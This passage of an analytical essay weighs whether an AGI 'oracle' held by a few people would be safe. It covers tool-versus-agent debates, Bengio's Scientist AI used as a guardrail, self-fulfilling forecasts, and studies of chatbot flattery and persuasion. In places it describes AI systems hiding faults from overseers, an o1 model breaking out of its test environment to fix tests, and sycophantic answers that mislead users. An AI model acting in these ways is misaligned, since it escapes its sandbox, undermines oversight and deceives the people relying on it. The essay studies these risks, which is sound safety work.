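Premise 1 is false for an agent, because an AI system with a bank account and a web browser can cause harm without anybody reading its output first. Premise 2 is much weaker, because people who supervise an agent often judge its work after it has acted. They could demand a plan beforehand, as they might with a genie, but they would still have to trust the agent to follow it.

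Premise 3 applies to any powerful AI. A group can guard an agent in the same building it would use for an oracle, though an oracle with no outgoing connection is probably a little harder to steal. Premise 5 also applies to any powerful AI, and its defenders hardly mention oracles.

Premise 4 depends partly on the type of machine. Any machine's owners could be greedy or ambitious, but the type of machine affects how easily they can act on it. A minister who asked an oracle for a plan to seize power would still need officers, clerks and technicians to carry it out, and some of them might refuse or talk. With a large number of obedient agents, the minister could do without many of those people. An oracle therefore gives some protection against its owners, whatever their character.

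Much of the argument can still hold without the assumption that AGI will be an oracle. Someone who accepts that AGI will be an agent needs another way to address the dangers in premises 1 and 2, but can still argue that a few people should control it because control by the public would be worse. The centralized government projects that researchers now examine would give a few people this kind of control.

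### A worked sum

To compare a few users with many, suppose that each user has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of committing a serious misuse, independently of the others. Each user then has a 99% chance of behaving well, so the chance that all *n* users do is 0.99ⁿ, and the chance of at least one misuse is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

With 10 users, that comes to about 9.6%. With 1,000 users it is over 99.99%.

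The lower chance of misuse favors the few, but the comparison also depends on how much damage each misuse would do. Expected harm is the chance of a misuse multiplied by the damage it does. If the damage is counted once however many people are guilty, as for a catastrophe that can happen only once, the expected harm is 0.0956 times the damage an insider would do under narrow access, and 0.99996 times the damage an outsider would do under wide access. Narrow access therefore has the lower expected harm only if an insider's misuse would be less than about 10.5 times as bad as an outsider's (0.99996 / 0.0956). If an outsider's misuse would kill 10,000 people, the small group is safer as long as an insider's would kill fewer than about 105,000.

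An insider could well exceed that limit because the victims would have no comparable machine, whereas an outsider who misuses a public oracle lives among 999 other people who have the same one.

The limit also depends heavily on the invented 1%.

| Chance of misuse per user | At least one misuse among 10 | At least one misuse among 1,000 | Narrow access is safer if insider misuse is less than |
|---|---|---|---|
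| 10% | 65% | almost 100% | 1.5 times as bad |
| 1% | 9.6% | over 99.99% | 10.5 times as bad |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 63% | 64 times as bad |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 95 times as bad |

Restricting access helps most when people are already fairly trustworthy. If each person has a 10% chance of misusing the machine, a group of ten will probably include someone who does, so keeping everyone else out gains little.

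Insiders and outsiders may also differ in how risky they are. If careful selection cut the risk to 0.1% per insider while outsiders stayed at 1%, the limit would rise from 10.5 to about 100. If power tempted the insiders and raised their risk to 5%, the limit would fall to about 2.5. The limit therefore depends on premise 4, and moderate disagreement about that premise can change it fortyfold.

For harms that can happen many times, such as fraud, it makes more sense to add up the damage from every misuse. Ten insiders would commit 0.1 misuses on average and a thousand users would commit 10, so wide access would be safer only if an insider's misuse did more than 100 times as much damage as an ordinary user's.

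The calculation covers only misuse. Soares thinks accidents are a far greater risk, and a machine that deceives its users could be just as dangerous with ten users as with a thousand. The calculation also leaves out whatever good the other 990 people would have done with the machine's answers.

It is also wrong about how insiders behave. The ten members of a controlling group would meet often, read the same briefings and perhaps pick their own successors. If they always acted as one, the chance of misuse would fall from 9.6% to 1%, because there would effectively be only one user. But no colleague would be left to object, and ten people acting together could do more damage than one. If the group required two members to approve every question, and the members were independent, the chance that at least two would be willing to misuse the machine would be only about 0.4%. If any willing member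 could always persuade a second, the chance would return to 9.6%.

Insiders can also all make the same honest mistake. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo expects hurried development to produce at least a few failures in which the AI system tries to stop people from noticing and fixing the problem. If all ten members relied on such a system for information, it could mislead all of them.

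Outsiders can check one another. In the interview with Altman about OpenAI's plans, Elon Musk said that many AIs would probably be better than a few. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* still held in November 2026 that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* goes further and proposes making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

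Their view changes the calculation if some users can stop others. Suppose the thousand outsiders block nine in ten of one another's attempts at misuse. The effective risk per outsider drops to 0.1%, the chance of at least one success drops to 63%, and an insider's misuse needs to be only 6.6 times as bad as an outsider's for wide access to be safer. If they block 99 attempts in 100, a thousand outsiders are no more likely to produce a catastrophe than ten unsupervised insiders. How many they could block would depend on the kind of attack. Engineers can sometimes fix a software flaw within hours of hearing about it, but a new virus may spread around the world before anyone has a vaccine.

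## Whether a machine that only answers would stay that way

According to premise 1, the machine only answers questions, so it can do harm only through a person. A builder can make this true at first by giving the machine only a screen. It might stop being true if searching for good answers leads the machine to pursue goals of its own, or if the owners connect it to something that can act. Even an oracle that nobody alters can change events, because people react to its forecasts.

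### The tool AI exchange

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, did not recommend donations to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. One of his objections was that the institute assumed AGI would be an agent. He thought it could be a tool like Google Maps, which scores many routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The program has no goal of getting the car anywhere, so it has no reason to trick the driver.

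Karnofsky described an agent and a tool as two short sets of instructions. Both first calculate which action would maximize a chosen quantity, given a fixed body of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely effects and the other actions that scored well. A programmer who can separate the calculation from the step that follows can build either one. Karnofsky thought a tool differed from the oracles the institute had discussed, which he understood as agents either locked in a box or carefully designed with the goal of being helpful. Because practically all software could already run as a tool, he held that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work".

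He also responded to two technical worries. A tool that improved its own code could stop after a set number of rounds, leaving a better tool. A tool that needed more data could recommend what to collect, and people could decide whether to collect it.

Yudkowsky argued in his 2008 post *Dreams of Friendliness* that even a question-answering machine needs goals. Almost any string of words is a wrong answer to a hard question, so a machine that reliably finds right answers must be steering toward them very effectively. He thought people overlook this because telling someone the time doesn't feel like pursuing a goal. He warned that a crudely specified goal of answering questions could end in disaster, for example if the machine filled the universe with tiny users asking easy questions.

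An obvious remedy is to forbid the machine to affect the world except through its answers, but it would break this rule just by running. Yudkowsky pointed out that a spinning hard drive can move things outside the room by the width of a neutron, and that such small disturbances can grow. If every option breaks the rule equally, the rule can't guide the machine's behavior. The builders would have to specify which effects matter, which is much of the problem they had hoped to avoid. Yudkowsky said that building an oracle properly was a large part of the work of building a safe AI of any kind, though he did not say it was impossible.

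In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky focused on what the short instructions leave out. Karnofsky had sketched a tool that scores every possible action, but no computer can do that for a hard problem. Anyone can work out what one turn does to a Rubik's Cube, but researchers took about 30 years to establish that some positions need 20 moves and none needs more. A tool that did better would have to invent new methods and write its own programs, so it would need much of what makes an agent powerful.

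The display step is also hard because the machine has to select what to tell the user, and its designers have to supply a standard for selecting. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the machine reports that death is near and unavoidable. The patient commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost. If the designers instead reward the machine for producing accurate beliefs in the user, they need a mathematical definition of an accurate belief, and nobody had one.

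The two men were partly discussing different things, since Karnofsky was concerned with what a program does with a result and Yudkowsky with how it gets one. A chess program searches hard for good moves but doesn't try to stop its owner from switching it off, so a directed search does not by itself give a machine aims in the outside world. Yudkowsky showed that the word "display" doesn't make a machine safe, but not that a machine able to search well must develop aims beyond the problem it was given.

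Drexler proposed a way to train an adviser without rewarding it for manipulation. If developers reward an adviser whenever a treaty lasts, it can get more reward by pushing the president toward whichever treaty is most likely to survive, so training favors manipulation. They could instead train it to estimate what would happen if the president signed and if the president refused. The adviser would then gain nothing by making either choice attractive, because its task takes the choice as given. Drexler warned that competition may still favor systems whose messages appeal to people for bad reasons.

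An AI adviser with no aims of its own can still recommend that people let it act as an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post on LessWrong, argues this from the case of a user who asks for the best realistic plan to achieve a goal with the resources at hand. The AI itself is the most capable of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it pursue the goal, and a perfectly honest tool would recommend that.

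### Why owners might prefer an agent

The best-known argument against tool AI is mostly about its owners. Gwern Branwen argues in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools in the market and be more intelligent.

The market argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process speeds up when one step gets faster. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, better software can at most double the speed of the whole process. Suppose an oracle takes one minute to answer and a committee takes an hour to approve the answer. Making the oracle a hundred times faster cuts the total from 61 minutes to just over 60. Removing the committee as well cuts it to under a second. As the machine gets faster, people account for a larger share of the delay, and an owner gains more by leaving them out.

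People may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, the humans at first selected most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square.

This argument is strong for trading and air combat but much weaker for the lung specialist. If testing a drug takes ten years, an hour of human review barely affects when patients receive it. By Amdahl's law, removing the committee would save almost no time, so it is worth keeping for the errors it might catch. The same is true of a treaty that takes months to negotiate, but not of a missile attack. The scientists and heads of state in the original picture would mostly ask questions whose answers take a long time to act on, and an oracle is at little disadvantage there.

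Gwern's second argument is that acting makes a system better at thinking. A researcher who can stop a trial early, or move patients to the more promising treatment, learns more from the same number of patients than one who must follow a fixed plan. Likewise, an AI system can learn more if it selects its own data, decides how long to work on each problem and looks things up. Gwern adds a short proof: an agent can always decline to act, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to decline. It also compares only performance, so it gives no reason to think the best agent is safe.

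Language models complicate this second argument. They acquired much of their ability by predicting a fixed collection of text, without acting in the world, which is close to how one would train a tool. But Gwern noticed that GPT-3, which was trained this way, could imitate agents well because its training text was full of people pursuing goals. A developer can therefore build a very capable system without training it to act, and still find that it behaves like an agent when prompted.

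Karnofsky had foreseen that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do so would probably ignore the Singularity Institute's safety theories too, so the right response was security to stop people from launching unsafe agents. His answer assumes the task is to restrain a few bad actors. If Gwern is right, ordinary companies and armies would each have a reason to build agents too, even if all of them would be safer with none.

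Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, once argued that this coordination problem favors oracles. However safe a design is, somebody will always be able to gain by trying a more powerful and less safe one, so society has to agree to stop somewhere. He thought oracles were a good place to stop because the rule is simple. An outside auditor might be able to check compliance with a rule that an AGI may only display pixels on a screen, but would find it much harder to decide how much impact an agent may have before it counts as dangerous. Byrnes also thought that a rogue employee could free a restrained agent by deleting the restraint. Turning an oracle into an agent would take more work, he thought, though this was "probably not that high a barrier".

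He marked the post as low in confidence, and in 2022 he added that it had errors and no longer reflected his thinking. The post also assumes that an honest oracle already exists. One commenter objected that no clear line separates AGI from ordinary software, so a company could defend each upgrade to its automatic systems as another narrow improvement.

A model can also comply with the pixel rule and still be part of an agent. The language model inside an agent, too, only produces text, but a separate program reads the text, runs parts of it as commands and sends back the results. An auditor who looked only at the model would find that it complied. To be of any use, the rule would have to cover everything that reads the screen.

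### Many bounded services

Gwern assumes that the choice is between one general tool and one general agent. Drexler held that broad capability could come from a large collection of services, each with a limited task. A translation service might draw on vast knowledge of the world and translate better than any human, but do nothing else. Other services would design software, check designs or develop new services. Together they could do almost any intellectual job, and even speed up AI research, without a single system that pursued long-term goals.

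On this view, a general agent offers customers little they can't get more safely elsewhere. Drexler also held that competition gives people little incentive to hand their strategic decisions to AI. The owner of a shipping company, for example, might let software route every truck but still decide personally whether to buy a rival.

Drexler admitted that AI services would bring dangers. For example, they could help bad actors and make it easier to build a dangerous agent. In a later statement quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he wrote that he took for granted the importance of concerns about agents. The post argues that anyone who can build well-behaved systems from such tools can probably build badly behaved ones by the same methods. Drexler therefore has a good answer to the claim that general capability requires an agent, but a weaker one to the claim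 that people will build agents anyway.

### How Scientist AI would work

Scientist AI, which Bengio's team set out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, is the most detailed attempt to build a powerful system with no goals. Its two main parts are a world model that proposes explanations and an inference machine that computes probabilities from them.

The world model generates theories about what caused a set of observations. It gives more weight to theories that predict the observations well and to shorter theories. Length is measured in bits, the ones and zeros needed to write the theory down, and each extra bit halves a theory's starting weight. The model keeps all the plausible theories instead of settling on one.

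The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is true. In principle, it computes a weighted average of every theory's predictions. There are far too many theories to list, so in practice a neural network would learn to approximate the average, partly from artificial examples that the world model generates.

Suppose two theories describe how a new drug affects the liver (the figures are invented). The second takes two more bits to write, so it starts with a quarter of the first one's weight. But the laboratory results are twice as likely if the second theory is right, so the weights become 4 to 2, or two thirds and one third. The first theory predicts a 3% risk of liver damage and the second predicts 30%. The system would report 12%, which is two thirds of 3% plus one third of 30%. A system that simply adopted the likelier theory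 would report 3%, and a company might go ahead with a trial because of that figure.

The design also separates what people write from what is true. If someone writes in a training document that the drug is harmless, the system records that they wrote it. It treats whether the drug is harmless as a separate, unobserved fact, which it has to infer from all the evidence, including the writer's possible motives.

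The team foresees three uses. Scientists could ask which theories fit their data and which experiment would best tell the theories apart, then run the experiment themselves. Developers could use the system as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the estimated chance of harm is above a set limit. With a limit of 5%, a guardrail that averaged the two liver theories would block the drug trial, while one that picked the more likely theory would let it through. Researchers could use the system to study whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, without having to trust an agent's advice.

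The claim that Scientist AI would have no goals depends on how the team defines an agent. They define it by its intelligence, its ability to affect the world, and its preference for some outcomes over others. They think an AI system needs all three to be dangerous in the ways they fear. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have very little ability to act and no preferences.

Several features are supposed to keep the system from having preferences. Training changes only its internal numbers, to fit a fixed set of data, and never rewards it for what happens after someone reads an answer. Each properly posed question has exactly one correct probability, so the system has no room to choose an answer for its effects. It keeps no memory from one question to the next, so it can't pursue a plan across them. A theory that contained a hidden agenda would also need extra bits to describe that agenda.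 Ten extra bits would make the theory 1,024 times less likely before any data is considered, and an elaborate agenda would need many more.

A user could still build an agent around a machine that only answers. Someone could ask what an agent would do next to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, type in the result and ask again. Bengio's team describes this loop and concludes that technical measures would need support from laws and treaties.

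### Its status in 2026, and its critics

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) turns part of the plan into a mathematical argument. The paper comes from LawZero, the research organization Bengio founded. It covers only the Predictor, the component that estimates probabilities, and offers definitions, requirements and proofs, not a trained system.

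The main theorem gives an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The Predictor would work behind a guardrail that withholds harmful answers, so to cause a disaster it would have to underestimate harm on many questions in a coordinated way. Very few of the possible Predictors do that. Training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers, so nothing in training particularly favors those few.

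Suppose a disaster required 20 separate underestimates, each with a 10% chance of happening by accident. If the errors were independent, the chance of all 20 would be 1 in 100 billion billion. If one underlying flaw produced all of them together, the chance would be 1 in 10. The paper's argument is more general, but it also depends on training not pushing the errors in the same direction.

Bengio and colleagues list what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but give no finished method for it. They also exclude mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Deliberate misuse is excluded too, so a closed oracle could meet every condition of the theorem and still give its owners a good plan for a coup.

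In the 2026 design, a separate program called the scaffold supplies whatever agency a task needs, and the Predictor checks the scaffold's proposals. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise describes a scaffold that receives a goal, makes a plan and might propose installing a software patch, while the Predictor forecasts what would happen. This is a plausible way to make agents safer, but it is quite different from a machine that only answers scientists' questions.

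The strongest criticism came from a commenter in an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, who liked the paper's direction but thought it drew too sharp a line between agents and everything else. A program that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone makes the top-rated move. The commenter also doubted that each question has only one permissible answer. Several complete theories might fit all the data but differ on what nobody has observed, and people might be unable to tell if a superintelligent system were choosing among them for its own ends. The commenter thought most of the safeguards would probably fail against a superhuman system.

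Another participant replied that training methods lie on a spectrum. At one end, a system rewarded for a company's share price over many years would almost certainly become a powerful agent. At the other, a system scored only on its immediate output, regardless of later effects, might still become an agent by accident, but this seems much less likely. The first commenter agreed about the spectrum but expected people to build agents out of oracles without quite meaning to. A third pointed out that some of the safety gain might disappear if systems at the safe end need much more computing power to reach the same ability.

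The most useful exchange was about whether acting on an oracle's advice makes the oracle an agent. The defender said it does not, and proposed testing whether the system changes its answer depending on how people will react. A dangerous agent does this to get the result it is after. If people plan to do the opposite of what it recommends, it recommends the opposite of what it wants them to do. An honest oracle gives the same answer whatever they plan to do with it. This seems right for most questions, but the defender set aside one exception, where giving the answer helps determine what is true.

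### A forecast that causes a bank run

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton used a bank run to explain what he called a self-fulfilling prophecy. A sound bank can fail if enough depositors believe it will, because they all withdraw their money at once. An oracle that published a bank's chance of failure would affect that belief.

The table gives an invented example. Low forecasts reassure depositors. Above 20%, each additional percentage point in the forecast frightens enough of them to raise the real risk by 2.25 points, up to 99%.

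| Chance of failure the oracle announces | Chance of failure after depositors react |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 32% | 32% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 72.5% |
| 99% | 99% |

Three forecasts of the bank's risk of failure would be accurate once the oracle announced them: 5%, 32% and 99%. The 32% forecast is unstable, because announcing 33% would raise the real risk to about 34%, and correcting the forecast to 34% would raise it further. The other two are stable, and the oracle could honestly report either, so its choice would largely decide whether the bank survives.

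Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, regards this choice as the danger. People consult an oracle in order to act on its answers, so its influence is not a fault. But any rule for picking among several true answers leaves room for a hidden preference, which could arise just from rewarding accuracy. A common score for forecasts is the squared error, which for a correct probability *p* averages *p*(1 − *p*). That comes to 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and 0.0099 for the 99% forecast. If training scored an oracle on events that its own published forecasts had influenced, it would favor the 99% forecast, and with it the bank run, because the near-certain collapse is easier to predict.

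Scientist AI's fixed training data would remove that reward, since published answers would not affect the score, but it would not settle which of the three answers to give. In 2025 Bengio's team suggested asking how likely an event would be if nobody ever saw the forecast. Heitzig objects that once someone reads the answer, the question is about a situation that no longer holds. Suppose rumors are going around and the bank has a 40% chance of failing if the oracle stays silent. Asked the team's question, the oracle truthfully answers 40%, the newspapers print it, and the chance rises to 50%.

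Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range of probabilities, chosen by a rule that leaves it no discretion. For simple questions, and under a mild assumption about how people react, the range runs from the probability if the oracle says nothing to the probability reached by repeatedly correcting the forecast for people's reaction to it. In a calm week, when the risk is 5% if the oracle says nothing, both ends are 5%, so it reports 5%. In the week of the rumors, corrections raise the forecast from 40% to 50%, then 72.5%, then 99%, so the oracle reports 40% to 99%.

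This removes the oracle's choice, but it has a drawback. In the week of the rumors, a forecast of 5% would also have come true, and announcing it would have saved the bank. Most people would want the oracle to do that, but an oracle that picks the forecast with the best consequences is steering events, which its builders were trying to prevent. Heitzig also describes a more neutral version that includes every self-fulfilling forecast. Here it would give a range of 5% to 99%, which favors no outcome but provides almost no information to a depositor.

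Restricting the oracle to a few readers helps more here than it does with most of the other problems. Suppose only the head of the central bank sees the forecast. Depositors can't react to it, but she can. If it is above 10%, she lends the bank money and the risk falls to 5%. If it is lower, she does nothing and the risk is 40%. No single forecast can be correct, because 40% would lead her to lend and 5% would lead her not to. She can avoid this by asking for the risk if she lends and the risk if she doesn't. The answers are 5% and 40%, and both remain true after she reads them. This works because she controls the condition in each question, which a million depositors could not do.

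Many real systems have a larger audience. Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a harmless tool, changes the traffic it predicts because thousands of drivers take its advice. Gwern notes that giving each driver the quickest route may make driving in an area worse for everyone. The program has no goals and issues no commands. Premise 1 is true of it, since it does harm only through people, but those drivers can't see the harm from their cars.

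### What the record shows

The leading AI systems of 2026 are agents, in the sense that developers sell them to carry out tasks and customers use them that way. This counts against Karnofsky's prediction about the default form of AGI and supports Gwern's economic argument. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion site to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a similar explanation, that laboratories are trying to build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them.

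That page also makes a stronger claim, that developers couldn't make docile tools just by wanting to, because training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven. As evidence it cites o1, an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. The example shows that a system trained to complete hard tasks can take steps nobody asked for, but it is weak evidence about a system trained only to estimate probabilities. In 2025 Bengio's team knew of no attempt to use their inference methods at the scale of the leading models.

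The record therefore mostly shows what developers chose under competition. They had a strong reason to build agents and no binding rule against it, so their choice is weak evidence about whether a capable oracle is possible. But it weighs heavily against the hope that AI would stay limited to answering questions by default.

In the original picture, one laboratory has the only AGI. Unlike today's companies, it would have no competitors to outrun, and its scientists would lose little by waiting an hour for a committee, so an oracle could last longer there than in any market. But the oracle's owners would still face wars and emergencies in which an hour mattered, and they could turn it into an agent with a fairly simple program. Premise 1 would then hold only if they kept deciding against this, so it would depend on premise 4, the good behavior of the controlling group.

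## Whether the people asking could judge the answers

If the owners let the machine do nothing but answer questions, it can cause harm only through a person who acts on its answers. This protects people only if that person can tell a good answer from a bad one. Premise 2 says that the askers can, but whether that is true depends mostly on the question. A mathematician can verify a machine's proof without trusting the machine, while a president may never find out whether its advice about a war was good.

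### Answers that need no trust

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up", with speeds that become infinite. According to Quanta Magazine, a group of 10,000 AI agents found the proof, running on a model the public could not use. Outsiders could still accept the result because OpenAI also released a version that the program Lean can check.

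In Lean, a proof is a piece of code. Each step has to follow from a definition, an axiom or an earlier step by fixed rules of logic. A small core program checks every step and rejects the proof if any of them fails. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the code or why, so a liar's proof is as good as any other if it passes. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) drew attention to the formal proof rather than to the theorem. Scientific American reported that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who used models from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, also used Lean to verify their proof of blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

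People still have to read the statement that the code proves. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's proof covers a fluid with a smooth outside force acting on it. Someone asking about a fluid with no outside force could run the check, see it pass, and have the answer to a different question. But the statement is far shorter than the proof, so specialists can read it carefully.

Few questions in the original picture have answers that a proof checker such as Lean could verify. The lung specialist can't check a claim about her protein that way, but she can test it in cells and mice, which would eventually expose most wrong answers. Answers are harder to judge when neither a proof nor an experiment can check them.

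### When experts have only their judgment

A scientist might ask an oracle which of two projects to spend the next three years on. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how well AI models make such choices in AI safety research. They had a model write research proposals and asked experienced researchers to score each one from 1 to 5. For each set, four researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

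Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. Afterwards, agreement rose to 68% among preferences held with strong confidence. Some disputes were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because somebody had misread the proposal. The team then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the recorded choice 77% of the time on the 92 remaining pairs.

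The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs. The margin of error is about ten percentage points, so even this result is hard to distinguish from guessing. Two other models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had too little time, apparently about ten minutes per proposal, and that the model could not search the web. More time might well raise both scores, but a head of state would often have no more than ten minutes to judge an answer.

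The human figures are the worrying part for premise 2. The experts reached 77% agreement only after the team had removed the pairs on which they were unsure or nearly indifferent. Experts can also agree and still be wrong. If a future model disagreed with them on a quarter of the pairs because its judgment was better, it would lose points on TASTE, which counts the experts' choice as the correct answer. Somebody would have to carry out both projects in a pair to find out who was right, and some of this research concerns AI systems that nobody has built yet.

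People can recognize that a machine is better than they are at planning and interpreting experiments, because they can compare the results. *TasteVal* (2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended research tasks. AI models planned experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding program ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempts by 24 recruited experts. But if a machine became equally good at choosing long-term research directions, people might not notice, or might believe it had happened when it had not.

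### President Lee asks Gemini

In October 2026, President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea showed the public how he had consulted an AI. The country had just abolished its prosecutors' office and set up two new bodies, the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency and the Prosecution Service, and Lee wanted the heads of both to attend Cabinet meetings. By custom, the heads of investigative bodies stayed away, since they may have to investigate the politicians in the room. The Chinese outlet 观察者网 reported in *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (2026), citing the Korean daily Chosun Ilbo, that no prosecutor general had attended in the 25 years from 2000 and that police chiefs had attended only three times.

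Kim Ji-yong, the first head of the new investigation agency, attended a meeting on October 20, and the opposition protested. Some opposition members had another reason to care about who supervises investigators. *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) explains that Lee's own trials on corruption allegations have been on hold since he took office.

The next day Lee published a post on X headed "I asked Gemini". He had asked Google's AI assistant whether the two agency heads could attend. According to the answer he posted, the case for keeping them out was wrong because the Government Organization Act places both agencies under the president's authority, and the objection was sophistry that denied the president's power to supervise the administration. Lee himself added that the heads of the forestry, fire and coast guard agencies already attended, and that he would not direct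 investigations into particular cases.

Newspapers disagreed about who wrote the line about sophistry. Son (2026), in *President uses Gemini to defend plans to invite prosecution chiefs*, attributed it to Lee, while the Segye Ilbo reporter 이 (2026), in *국정현안 ‘AI답변’ 근거 삼은 李대통령… 적절성 지적*, and the Chosun Ilbo attributed it to Gemini. It probably came from Gemini, since Lee presented the text as an answer he had received. The confusion shows how a leader can convey a harsh accusation through a chatbot without quite making it himself. 이 also reported criticism that Lee had relied on a private company's AI in a legal dispute when he could have cited a formal legal review or an official interpretation.

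Lee's opponents then put their own questions to Gemini, and so did the Chosun Ilbo.

| Who asked | The answer they reported |
|---|---|
| President Lee | Keeping the agency heads out contradicts the law |
| Kim Jae-won, opposition People Power Party | Attendance could make the agencies look less independent |
| Yoon Sang-hyun, same party | Regular attendance is inappropriate |
| Na Kyung-won, same party | Using the president's supervisory power to justify attendance could threaten the agencies' neutrality |
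| Chosun Ilbo | Attendance is unusual under the Cabinet's rules, and in principle the agency heads are not among those who attend |

Others cited Gemini in criticizing the president himself. Jang Dong-hyeok, the leader of the People Power Party, said he had asked it about President Lee's trials and was told that of course they should resume. Lee Jun-seok, a former leader of a smaller party, asked why the country shouldn't just replace the president with Gemini.

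Most of these answers can be true together. The law may allow the president to invite an investigator, and the invitation may still damage public trust in the investigator. Lee seems to have asked mainly about the law, while Kim asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the agencies' neutrality. Na accused the president of getting "a biased answer through a biased question", but her own question may have been no more neutral. Only the Chosun Ilbo's answer directly contradicts Lee's on what the rules provide. The wording of the questions may not explain every difference between the answers. *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026) cites two researchers, Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler, who note that chatbots can answer identical questions differently.

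Lee defended himself on October 22, saying he already knew the answer and had cited Gemini to show that his critics contradicted basic logic and facts. His spokesman, Sung Ki-hong, said the president "only checked facts on laws with the AI" and had not asked it how to govern. That distinction is reasonable, and the text of the Act is a checkable fact. But anyone can read the Act, so Lee could have quoted it without citing Gemini. Sung also said people could easily verify the law by asking Gemini, but Gemini's answer has to be checked against the law.

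Lee already knew that Gemini's answers could be flawed when he published an answer that suited him. In April he had met Demis Hassabis, whose company makes Gemini. *President Lee*, in Asia Business Daily, reported that he said he used the program frequently and that he raised doubts about its behavior. According to the Chosun Ilbo, he said its answers were sometimes beside the point.

A Korean reporter asked the computer scientist Joanna Bryson how anyone could tell whether a president who uses an AI assistant is still in control. In her published answers, *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (Bryson, 2026), she wrote that the more important people's decisions are, the more they need to be "immersed in a network that holds that power to account". She saw no simple way to monitor whether someone is using AI well, but she wrote that leaders should say where their knowledge comes from so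 that others can check it. A chatbot may cite a source that had nothing to do with how it produced the answer, but readers can still see whether the source supports the claim. For hard questions, Bryson tries several independent models, preferably from different countries.

By that standard, South Korea coped fairly well. Lee disclosed what he had used, and within two days his opponents had used the same system against him. They could because Gemini is open to everyone. Had he consulted a secret oracle, the country would have had one answer and no way to see how a different question changed it. President Trump's practice is closer to consulting a secret oracle. Han reports that when journalists on Air Force One asked him how he uses AI, he replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that."

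### Flattery and persuasion

In experiments, chatbots often side with the person asking. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues, 2025) compared how humans and 11 AI models responded to people who described something they had done. The models endorsed the user's conduct about 50% more often than humans did, even when the user mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone.

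The team then ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 participants. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering version were more convinced afterward that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. These were conflicts with friends and relatives, and nobody has shown that presidents react the same way in disputes with foreign governments. But presidents also want to be right, and they usually have fewer people around them who will tell them they are wrong.

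Flattery is a problem for premise 2 because it affects how users judge an answer's quality. If people simply disliked flattery, they would learn to discount it. A company that trains its model on customers' ratings has a reason to make the problem worse. A closed oracle would have the advantage of not having to please a mass of customers, but its builders might still want to please the few heads of state who fund or protect them.

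Persuasive answers raise a related difficulty. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that measured how far people's opinions moved when 76,977 participants discussed 707 political issues with 19 AI models. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. The researchers also checked more than 466,000 factual claims from the conversations and found that where these methods made a model more persuasive, they tended to make its claims less accurate.

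An oracle's owners would presumably train it for accuracy, so they may not face this trade-off. But the experiments show that people can't test an answer's accuracy by how convincing they find it, so a minister who finds an answer compelling and full of facts still has little evidence that the facts are right.

However, bad advice from an AI may be no worse than bad advice from a person. In an older experiment, *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), participants read some advice, rolled a die and reported the number, which gave them a chance to lie for money. Honest reports of a fair die average 3.5. After advice encouraging dishonesty, reports averaged 4.59 if an AI had written it and 4.58 if a person had. After advice encouraging honesty, the averages were 4.00 for AI and 3.92 for human writers. When participants had to guess who had written the advice, 401 out of 803 were right, about what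 chance would give. The AI wrote ordinary short texts, so the result has little bearing on a machine that argues far better than any person.

### Chess with an advisor who may be hostile

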